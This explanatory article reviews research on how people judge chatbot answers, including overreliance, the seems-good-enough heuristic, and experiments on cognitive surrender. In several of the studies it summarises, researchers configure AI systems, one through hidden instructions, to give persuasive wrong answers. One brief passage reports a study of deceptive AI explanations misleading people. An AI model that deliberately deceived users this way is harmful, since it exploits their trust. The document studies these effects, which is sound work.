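# How people judge AI answers: looking for obvious flaws and accepting what seems good enough

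## Reliance, overreliance and checking: the terms and where they come from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent prose. Some answers are wrong, and the reader has to decide which to use. For example, a tenant asks a chatbot how many days a landlord has to return a deposit. The chatbot replies with a short paragraph that gives the limit as thirty days, the reason for the rule, and what to do if the money does not arrive. The tenant reads it, sees nothing odd, and writes to the landlord citing thirty days.

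One theory is that the tenant used the seems-good-enough heuristic. A person who follows it scans an AI answer for obvious flaws and accepts the answer if they notice none.

A heuristic is a quick rule of thumb that usually works. This one fails when an error doesn't produce a visible flaw, which is a defect that a reader can notice in the answer without outside knowledge. The paragraph would have had a visible flaw if it had given thirty days in its first line and fourteen in its last. But if it gives thirty days throughout and the law allows twenty-one, the tenant can't detect the error just by reading the paragraph.

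The name is a descriptive label with no known author. "Good enough" has an older use in research on language. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) explains that it refers to the theory that people often analyse a sentence only in part, and that this partial reading is enough for everyday communication. Hong (2026), in *When AI Output Becomes "Good Enough"*, uses the phrase in a sense closer to the one here. Some of the university students Hong interviewed checked what a chatbot told them, while others accepted answers that seemed good enough for the task. Hong's phrase is broader, since an answer can be good enough because it is useful or because the task hardly matters.

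Some users describe the heuristic without naming it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and asked an open question about whether, why and how they check AI output. One respondent usually reads the answer over and, "if something seems off", asks another person or looks it up. Of the 890 usable replies, 11% gave a suspicious-looking result as a reason to check. The true share is probably higher, because the question did not suggest this reason. In the same month, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 American AI users how much they agreed that they do not fact-check "unless the information seems obviously false". The average was 3.12 out of 5, close to the midpoint, so these self-reports do not settle how common the heuristic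 is.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Reliance means acting on an AI answer or adopting it as one's own. Researchers distinguish this behaviour from the feeling of trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. How much people rely on a system therefore does not depend only on how much they trust it.

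Overreliance means relying on a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. These definitions depend on whether the decision to accept or reject the answer was correct, not on how carefully the person checked it. A tenant who accepts "thirty days" as an answer after ten seconds of reading has relied on it appropriately if it happens to be correct. A lawyer who studies a wrong answer for an hour and then uses it has overrelied.

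Verification means testing an answer against something outside it, such as a source, a calculation or the result of running the code. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists similar acts: comparing external sources, asking an expert and opening the cited references. Rereading the answer, however carefully, does not count. In surveys, a respondent who reports "checking" an answer may mean either verifying it or rereading it.

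Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate doubt, verification and reliance, and point out that much of the research runs them together. A person can do any one of them without the others:

- Doubting without checking. Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed twenty people who get news from AI. According to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), these users know the answers are imperfect and use them anyway. Some scan the citations for a familiar outlet and never click.
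- Checking without doubting. One of Kelley's respondents checks every answer because company policy requires it.
- Relying without doubting or checking, as the tenant did.

Checking can also fail. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verification, but fewer reported getting better at judging the accuracy of outputs.

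Blanchard and colleagues describe two sources of doubt. A reader may doubt an answer because of something in it, such as an implausible claim, an inconsistency or a conflict with what the reader already knows. A reader may also doubt an answer because they know that its kind of content, such as legal provisions or citations, is prone to errors. People using the seems-good-enough heuristic rely on the first kind of doubt. A tenant who had learned that chatbots often get legal deadlines wrong would have looked up the figure even if the paragraph had no obvious flaws.

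### How experiments measure reliance

In the simplest design, researchers choose an answer they know to be false, present it as the AI's, and count how many participants give it as their own. This agreement rate, taken over wrong answers only, measures overreliance directly but reveals little about its cause. A participant who agrees may have scanned the answer and found nothing wrong, never read it, or already held the same false belief, and the rate does not distinguish between these cases.

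To deal with the participant who was wrong already, many experimenters ask for an answer first, then show the AI's, then allow a revision. The design comes from older research on how people take advice from one another. It yields a switch rate, which *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) defines as how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. Where the answer is a number, researchers can compute the weight of advice:

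weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Someone who guesses 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.75.

The switch rate combines changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and described two measures that separate them. Relative AI reliance, which ten of the experiments used, is how often the person switches to the right answer when they start wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance, which nine used, is how often the person keeps their answer when they start right and the AI is wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI start with the same mistake.

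They also require a first answer from the person, and the tenant had none. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the person can make their own prediction about each case. People often turn to a chatbot because they can't answer the question themselves. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants to commit to an answer beforehand, which may also make them think harder than they would at home.

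Scores for appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at judging advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Their appropriate reliance was 61.8% with plain advice and 66.9% when the AI broke its advice down by type of input and explained it. The higher-scoring groups followed the advice more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Anyone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75%, above all the groups. The totals for the whole experiment imply that participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they could tell the two apart, though weakly.

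*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) measured checking by tracking how often people hovered over or clicked the references in chatbot answers. Both rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at roughly 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking, and satisfaction was high almost everywhere. The paper interprets the low rates as a sign that users go by plausibility, but an unopened link is equally consistent with a user who never considered plausibility. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 94.7% said that they verify some of the time. Both findings can be true, because a person who checks one answer in ten verifies "some of the time", and people also check by searching elsewhere.

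There is less direct evidence on doubt than on reliance or verification. Of the eighteen studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification, and only two examine doubt.

In most of the experiments, the researchers also decide how many answers are wrong and how hard the errors are to spot, so a rate of overreliance applies to that set of errors and cannot be used to estimate how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use. In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI, and 20 recruited lay people or online crowd workers. Comparisons within one experiment, such as between obvious and hidden errors or between high and low stakes, are more reliable.

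### Satisficing, automation bias and two kinds of thinking

The oldest idea behind the heuristic dates from the 1950s. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, argued that, contrary to the standard picture of decision-making, people lack the time, information and mental capacity to compare every option and pick the best. They satisfice, in Simon's word, by setting a threshold and taking the first option that meets it. Berens (2023), in *Generative AI, misinformation, and the Plausibility Loophole*, applied the idea to ChatGPT within months of its release, arguing that people use it as a shortcut for decisions they don't much care about and so settle for a plausible answer.

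The seems-good-enough heuristic is a kind of satisficing with an unusual threshold. A diner who satisfices wants a restaurant that is near enough and cheap enough, and a bad restaurant can fail on either count. The tenant accepts an answer if nothing in it seems odd, so a well-written false answer passes as easily as a true one.

The term "automation bias" comes from research on aviation and industrial control. In the 1990s, as cockpits and control rooms gained more automatic aids, psychologists described operators who followed a machine's signal instead of checking their other instruments. An operator could act on a false alarm (an error of commission) or miss a real fault because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). Ibrahim and colleagues trace the present vocabulary to this period, when, in 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley paired the "misuse" of automation (overreliance) with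 its "disuse" (underreliance).

Psychologists also distinguish fast thinking, which is automatic and takes little effort, from deliberate thinking, which is slow and tiring. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the pair famous as System 1 and System 2. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) uses this distinction and Simon's account of limited minds as background for analyzing how language models affect human knowledge. Accepting and checking correspond only loosely to fast and deliberate thinking. A reader can notice a contradiction without making any effort, and a person who habitually looks things up may start to verify an answer without deciding to.

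### When the output became prose

An operator who wants to test a warning light has to check other dials. A chatbot's answer includes reasons, so a reader can examine those and feel they have checked the answer, even though the reasons come from the same source. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that language models present fabricated content in the same confident language as fact, and readers tend to take fluency, the ease with which they read and understand a text, as a sign of truth. Blanchard and colleagues add that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate. Readers who already like the conclusion may examine the reasons even less closely, according to earlier research that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites.

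Prose can also be partly right. The tenant's paragraph might state the rule correctly and get the number wrong, and the tenant might use one and ignore the other. Measures built for a machine that outputs a single label, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", can't score that well. The ordinary ways of judging a source don't carry over easily to chatbots either. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots pose a new problem.

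### Four views of what users do

There are four competing views of what happens between reading an answer and using it. They overlap, and the same person may fit different views on different days, but each leads to a prediction that an experiment can test.

- People look for flaws and accept what passes. If so, they should reject wrong answers with a visible flaw far more often than equally wrong answers without one.
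- People accept AI answers without examining them, which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call cognitive surrender. Acceptance should then stay high even when the flaw is in plain sight.
- People check when checking is worth the effort. Raising the stakes or making verification easier should produce more of it, with the answer itself unchanged.
- Human checking is sound, but AI writing lacks the signs of error on which it depends. Readers should then catch a mistake more often in clumsy or hesitant prose than in the polished prose of a chatbot.

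## The view that people look for flaws and accept what passes

On this view, a person who reads an AI answer takes four steps:

1. Read the answer, or as much of it as seems necessary.
2. While reading, scan for a visible flaw.
3. If no flaw turns up, accept the answer.
4. If one does, look further or reject the answer.

On this view, people accept an answer unless they notice a flaw. The tenant had no reason to believe that the limit was thirty days and never looked for one. People scan for flaws as they read, so they can follow this rule without being aware of it.

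Some users are aware that they accept answers when they see no obvious flaw. *RELIC* (2023) presents a tool that generates several AI answers to the same request and marks where they support or contradict one another. One person who tried it said, about details, "I can accept if there is no contradiction." A ChatGPT user interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) could sometimes tell that an answer was wrong from the feeling "that was a weird way to say it". Awkward phrasing is weak evidence of a mistake, but people can notice it when they scan an answer.

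*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) puts forward a closely related view, that users assume an answer is right when it "sounds right". This is a slightly stricter test than the seems-good-enough heuristic, under which readers accept an answer about an unfamiliar subject if nothing in it sounds wrong, even though it may not sound right to them either.

A reader who scans for flaws can miss a wrong answer because it has no visible flaw, as in the tenant's case, or because the reader overlooks the flaw. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers in which the reader notices a flaw, so it depends on how often wrong answers have visible flaws and how often readers notice them.

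### Good-enough reading

Research on language helps to explain why readers miss obvious flaws. The theory that people analyse a sentence only as far as the task requires dates from 2002. That year, the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and two colleagues argued in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* that people often misunderstand the sentences they read or hear.

*The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) reviews evidence that people overlook flaws in what they read or hear. When asked how many animals of each type Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Most people also overlook the problem in "Where should the authorities bury the survivors?" The flaw in this second question is visible in the strict sense that a reader can spot it knowing only what "survivors" means.

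People also hold on to two readings of a sentence that cannot both be true. In "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", Mary is bathing herself and the baby is playing. Yet most readers say, when asked, that Mary bathed the baby. They seem to build the meaning from short stretches of words and do little to reconcile the pieces. In another experiment, participants judged sentences such as "While Katie fixed the car hit a fire hydrant" to be grammatical about a third of the time. That sentence has no grammatical reading, although "Katie fixed the car" is fine by itself. Similarly, every sentence in a chatbot's answer can be acceptable alone while two of them contradict each other, which a reader will notice only by comparing them.

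Listeners also mentally correct what they hear. When someone swaps two words and says "I left the briefcase in my cigar," the listener usually understands what they meant. This habit is useful in conversation, where speakers constantly make slips, but it hinders a reader who is supposed to catch mistakes.

Readers also attend to some parts of a text more closely than others. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), participants saw a short text twice and tried to spot a word that had changed. How much detail they took in depended on which part of the text the wording emphasised. If this holds for AI answers, readers should miss more errors in a subordinate clause than in the opening sentence.

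The theory of good-enough reading is in dispute. In *Good enough processing*, Frances (2024) reviewed 531 works that cite the 2002 paper and found only 21 that directly tested its claims on healthy adults. Their results were mixed. One reanalysis concluded that readers rarely leave an ambiguity unresolved. Another study found that how deeply people process an ambiguous word such as "bank" depends partly on the task. When a later phrase showed that the word meant a river bank, readers reliably took this in only if the task called for deeper reading. Ferreira and Patson add that people may try harder to understand sentences in a laboratory than elsewhere because they assume the experimenter wants them to.

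### Good-enough explanations

Loose reading explains why a person might miss a flaw, but not why they then believe the answer. Research on explanations helps account for that belief.

Philosophers have long discussed the rule that a person should believe whichever explanation best accounts for the facts. *Explanatory Consolidation* (2020) describes one difficulty with this rule. The best explanation anyone has thought of may still be poor, and there may be a better one that nobody has thought of. Many philosophers therefore add the condition that the explanation must be good enough in its own right.

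*Best, Second-Best, and Good-Enough Explanations* (2018), by Igor Douven and Patricia Mirabile, reports three experiments on whether people reason this way. The quality of an explanation was a better predictor of whether participants would accept it than its prior probability was. Participants were less willing to accept the better of two explanations if the other was also good.

Both results matter for chatbots, although the experiments did not involve AI. A chatbot can give a good explanation for a false claim, and by default it gives one answer with one set of reasons. The tenant saw reasons for thirty days but none for twenty-one, so the question still seemed settled.

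In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated enough. The feeling normally comes with understanding, but a text can produce it without conveying any. If Nguyen is right, a clear explanation makes an answer believable and also makes the reader stop asking questions.

### What a clean scan is worth

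How much safer is an answer after a reader has scanned it and noticed nothing? That depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of right answers in which the reader thinks they see a flaw. Wrong answers that pass the scan make up e(1 − d) of all answers, and right answers that pass make up (1 − e)(1 − f). So:

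chance that an answer which passed is wrong = e(1 − d) ÷ [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a reader rejects 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the reader accepts 70 of the 100 wrong ones and 855 of the 900 right ones, so about 7.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the reader rejected 80% of the wrong answers instead, the reader would accept only 20 of them, and about 2.3% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

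The weaker reader checks every answer, yet the chance that an answer they don't flag is wrong falls by only a quarter, from 10% to 7.6%. Noticing a flaw is much more informative, since 30 of the 75 answers they flag (40%) are wrong. It makes sense for this reader to take a noticed flaw seriously, but finding none should make them only slightly more confident in an answer.

A pass is evidence that an answer is right only if the reader flags wrong answers more often than right ones (*d* > *f*). If 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a reader flags 5% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, 10% of the accepted answers are still wrong. If *d* is lower than *f*, accepted answers are wrong more often than the chatbot's answers as a whole. This can happen when the truth is surprising, because right answers then look odder than wrong ones.

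Improving a chatbot doesn't necessarily make it much safer to accept answers that show no obvious flaws. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Every reader notices the flaws in 50 of the wrong answers, but readers flag the other 50 only as often as they flag right answers. About 5.3% of accepted answers are then wrong. If developers fix the 50 visible errors, the chatbot's error rate halves, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls only to 5%, because readers were already catching the errors that were fixed.

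### Sixteen people thinking aloud

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies relevant to this view. In one, in June 2024, the researchers watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. One question was general knowledge, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, one was about health or law, and one was in mathematics. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT supplied, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

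ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 cases and wrong in 13, and in one more case it didn't answer. The participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. They therefore rejected 31% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones, which is close to the weaker reader in the worked example. Their judgment lowered the share of wrong answers from 28% of those they received to 21% of those they accepted. These numbers are small. Some of the rejections also came from opening sources or questioning ChatGPT further, so scanning alone achieved less than this.

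The sessions also show what people do after noticing a flaw. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, sent three more rounds of messages to pin down each date, and reached the right answer. Another participant lost some trust in ChatGPT after seeing it answer simple questions inconsistently, and submitted a different answer from ChatGPT's.

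One participant initially missed an error that left no visible flaw in the answer. The puzzle involved placing a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each square after that. ChatGPT based its calculation on the wrong board size. The participant judged the answer correct, then looked at the sources and discovered the mistake. Rereading the answer would not have helped anyone who didn't know how big a Go board is.

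In the second half of each session, participants tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT whether it was sure or telling it to explain step by step. In 44 of 47 cases they submitted the same answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, although it can repeat a wrong answer.

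### The experiment with Theta

Kim and colleagues preregistered their second study and recruited 308 American adults online in August 2024. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and for each question saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity so that they could vary whether the answer was right, whether an explanation followed it, and whether it came with links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. The researchers didn't tell participants this or give them feedback.

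Kim and colleagues measured reliance by how often participants agreed with Theta. The last column below follows from the other two.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 54% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49% |

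Explanations raised participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51, so whatever participants based these ratings on did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations also reduced curiosity. Participants could write a follow-up question for Theta, although they would not see a reply. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71.4% wrote one after an answer without an explanation, compared with 28.2% after an answer with one. The drop was almost as large for wrong answers, from 65.3% to 27.6%. This is what we would expect from Nguyen's argument.

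Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said that single-sentence answers "felt incomplete". These people treated a missing explanation like a visible flaw. Most participants still agreed with most of the unexplained answers.

Sources had a more useful effect, lowering agreement with wrong answers and raising agreement with right ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and only 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Those who had sources but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may come from other differences between those who clicked and those who didn't.

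In every row of the table, about half of the accepted answers were wrong, no better than chance. The choice of questions explains much of this. Kim and colleagues tested 32 questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One was whether more people have been to the surface of the moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench (the answer is the trench). On questions like this, a right answer can seem wrong, so judging by plausibility makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

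### Answers that contradict themselves

The most important result for this view came from something the researchers had not planned. To produce the wrong explanations, they had asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. On rereading the 12 explanations, they found that three contradicted themselves:

- One answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
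- One answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
- One answered that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

Participants agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% on average when there was no explanation. A consistent explanation therefore made a wrong answer more persuasive, but a self-contradictory one did not.

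The comparison supports this view. All the answers in it were wrong, and people rejected those with a visible flaw nearly twice as often as the others (30.3% against 16.7%). Reasons persuade readers, but they also give them more text in which to notice a problem. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) similarly reports that participants could notice inconsistencies in the AI's figures when it showed its working.

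Participants gave the wrong answer seven times out of ten, even though the evidence against it was on the screen. The responses were under 180 words long and required no specialist knowledge, and Kim and colleagues expected that most people could notice the contradictions. The instructions had also warned that Theta's responses might be "inaccurate, incomplete, and inconsistent". If people do look for flaws, many miss them or don't act on what they find.

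Even someone who caught every contradiction would have missed most of the wrong explanations. If they rejected only the three contradictory ones, they would have accepted the other 9 wrong explanations along with the 12 right ones, so 43% of what they accepted would have been wrong.

### How far the result can be trusted

The comparison has a serious weakness, because only three of the wrong explanations contained contradictions and Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictory answers were all about Brazil, body water or egg-laying mammals, while the consistent wrong answers were about other topics. Perhaps the claim that two thirds of a continent's people live in one country was simply harder to believe.

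The difficulty of the questions affects the level of agreement. Many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before they saw Theta's, so the difference in agreement between consistent and contradictory answers is more informative than either level alone.

Other features of the experiment could push the results in either direction. An AI that is wrong half the time gives an attentive person more reason for suspicion than an ordinary chatbot does. But every participant received $3.75 however well they did, so they had little reason to make an effort. Participants also had to choose one of two answers and could not search the web. Someone who noticed a contradiction and wanted to look further, as the view predicts, could do so only if that response included sources.

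In a later experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem of assignment. They used the same questions and the same fictitious Theta with 604 people in August 2025. For every question, they prepared a contradictory and a consistent version of both the right and the wrong answer, then assigned the versions at random. They told the model that wrote the contradictions to put them in the middle of the paragraph, where a careful reader would probably catch them and a skimmer would not.

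Agreement was 85.15% for consistent answers and 62.33% for contradictory ones. The topic can't explain this gap, so contradictions make people less likely to accept an answer. But both figures combine right and wrong answers, so some people who reacted to a contradiction were rejecting a true answer. Half of the answers contradicted themselves, far more than people would see in ordinary use, and participants who noticed one contradiction may have started looking for others. The study also isn't fully independent confirmation, because two of its researchers had worked on the earlier study.

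Some of Chen's participants watched a short video before answering the questions. It presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. In this group, agreement was 87.26% for consistent answers and 57.05% for contradictory ones. The video made people react more strongly to contradictions without making them more suspicious of everything.

Evidence about faulty logic, a flaw readers can notice without knowing the facts, points the same way. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people rated whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Half the verdicts were false. When verdicts came with explanations, false ones were more persuasive than honest ones, but they lost credibility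 if the explanation did not logically support the verdict. As in Kim's experiment, though, the valid and invalid false explanations concerned different statements. People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not necessarily less likely to be misled by the false explanations.

### How many people noticed the contradictions

The agreement figures don't directly measure how many people noticed a contradiction, because readers who notice one still don't know which half to believe and may agree with Theta anyway. Suppose that people who missed the contradictions agreed with Theta as often as people who read consistent answers. If everyone who noticed a contradiction rejected Theta's answer, then about 16% of readers noticed in Kim's experiment and 27% in Chen's. If those who noticed instead picked one of the two options at random, half of them would still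 have agreed with Theta, and the estimates rise to 41% and 65%. The estimates would be higher still if some people noticed the contradiction and decided it didn't matter.

Participants' own accounts fit the lower end of this range. In Kim's experiment, contradictory explanations led to about 21 more rejections than there would have been at the rejection rate for consistent ones. At the end, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself. One had worked out that Brazil's share of the population was closer to 50% than to two thirds. Judging by the ratings, many others saw nothing wrong. On average, participants rated contradictory explanations 5.13 out of 7 for how well they justified the answer, compared with 5.59 for consistent ones.

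## The view that people accept AI answers without examining them

Some participants who accepted Theta's self-contradictory answers may have looked for flaws and missed them, but others may never have looked. For example, a tenant might ask an AI about a deposit, pick "thirty days" out of the answer and write to the landlord without examining the rest. The tenant would send the same letter even if the last line of the answer gave fourteen days.

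Shaw and Nave (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

### AI as a third system

The title plays on Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Kahneman's two systems, intuition and deliberation, both operate inside a person's head. Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3, which reasons outside the head. They argue that theories of decision-making need this third system because people now take answers from AI that neither their intuition nor their deliberation produced.

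In many two-system theories, people answer by intuition and deliberate only when they sense a conflict or feel unsure. Shaw and Nave argue that a fluent, confident AI answer weakens this sense of conflict or uncertainty, so deliberation may never begin. The answer also seems to come from careful analysis, although the user made almost no effort to get it. Social habits may add to the effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, observe that people treat conversational systems much like a friend or a trusted expert.

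Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, an older term for handing a limited task to a tool. A diner who splits a bill with a calculator offloads the division, but has already decided which numbers to divide and would notice if each person's share came out larger than the bill. Someone who surrenders gives the tool the whole question, including the judgment of whether the answer makes sense.

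The tenant could use a chatbot in several ways:

- Offloading: the tenant asks the chatbot to find the relevant law, then reads it and works out the deadline.
- Surrender: the tenant thinks about the question for a moment, asks the chatbot, and takes its answer as their own.
- Autopilot, Shaw and Nave's term for using AI with no thought at all: the tenant pastes the landlord's email into the chatbot and sends back whatever it writes.

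Offloading can gradually turn into surrender. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw describes people who get good results from AI on a structured task such as coding, come to trust it, and then rely on it for questions it answers less accurately.

Shaw and Nave's theory is less extreme than the claim that people never scan, because it rules out a scan only in autopilot. Their phrase "minimal" scrutiny implies some scrutiny, and their description of surrender allows for a brief intuitive reaction to the AI's answer. They also say that an answer that violates expectations can prompt a person to deliberate, which is close to the flaw-scanning view.

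### The puzzles

Shaw and Nave tested their theory with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the ball's price.

Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Testing the wrong answer takes only simple addition, which is easier than finding the right one by algebra or trial and error.

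Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles of this type, reworded because many people know the originals. Participants typed their own answers, and those with access to a chatbot (ChatGPT running GPT-4o) could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. On any other subject it behaved normally.

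They preregistered all three experiments, which together involved 1,372 people:

- In Study 1, 359 people came to a university laboratory. Two thirds of them had the chatbot and the rest worked alone.
- In Study 2, all 485 participants had the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle.
- In Study 3, 450 people took part online under similar conditions without a time limit. For about half of them, each right answer earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and the software told them after every puzzle whether they had been right.

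### How often people followed the chatbot

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. The table shows how often they then gave its answer as their own. The last column assumes that they received right and wrong advice equally often.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Share of followed advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 46% |
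| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 48% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 52% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 48% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 38% |

Without rewards and feedback, participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong. In Study 3, this group rejected 20.0% of the wrong advice and 12.4% of the right advice, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

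Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments combined, participants who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. News reports often give the overall rate of acceptance as 80%, as Constantin (2026) does in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, but that figure comes from Study 1.

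All these rates exclude puzzles on which participants didn't consult the chatbot. In Study 1, participants consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it would give a wrong answer, so they adopted the wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

Participants' scores depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. In Study 1, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both chatbot figures include puzzles on which people didn't consult it. Nave stressed in the conference call that wrong advice left people worse off than they would have been without AI.

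Even so, having the chatbot helped slightly on average. The two scores average about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, so surrender was not a bad strategy for a person who finds these puzzles hard. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. But someone who checked each answer with a quick sum could have kept the benefit of the right answers and avoided much of the harm from the wrong ones.

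Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, people with access rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy, and it was not reliably lower among those who had received more wrong answers. In Study 3, where participants rated each answer separately, they were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

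### What rewards and feedback changed

In Study 3, rewards and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People who received them also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of all advice. This suggests that some people in the group without rewards and feedback could have caught the errors but had not tried.

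Shaw and Nave included the feedback partly to find out why people defer to the chatbot. If people defer because they believe it is accurate, seeing it fail should make them stop. The rate of following wrong advice fell from 80.0% to 57.7%, which suggests that this belief explains part of the behaviour. It may not explain the rest, since most people still followed wrong advice. Shaw and Nave also introduced the money and the feedback together, so their results cannot show how much each contributed to the drop.

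The improvement also looks smaller when compared with how people did alone. On the one puzzle without a chatbot, people with rewards and feedback were right 64.2% of the time, and the others were right 42.4% of the time. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, these scores were 45.5% and 30.7%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group and about 12 in the other. Rewards and feedback made people better at the puzzles but did not reduce the harm from wrong advice.

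### Who resisted

In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants avoided bad advice by using the chatbot once or never, and their scores resembled those of people without one. These 170 participants trusted AI less than the frequent users and enjoyed effortful thinking somewhat more, but they scored no higher on a short intelligence test.

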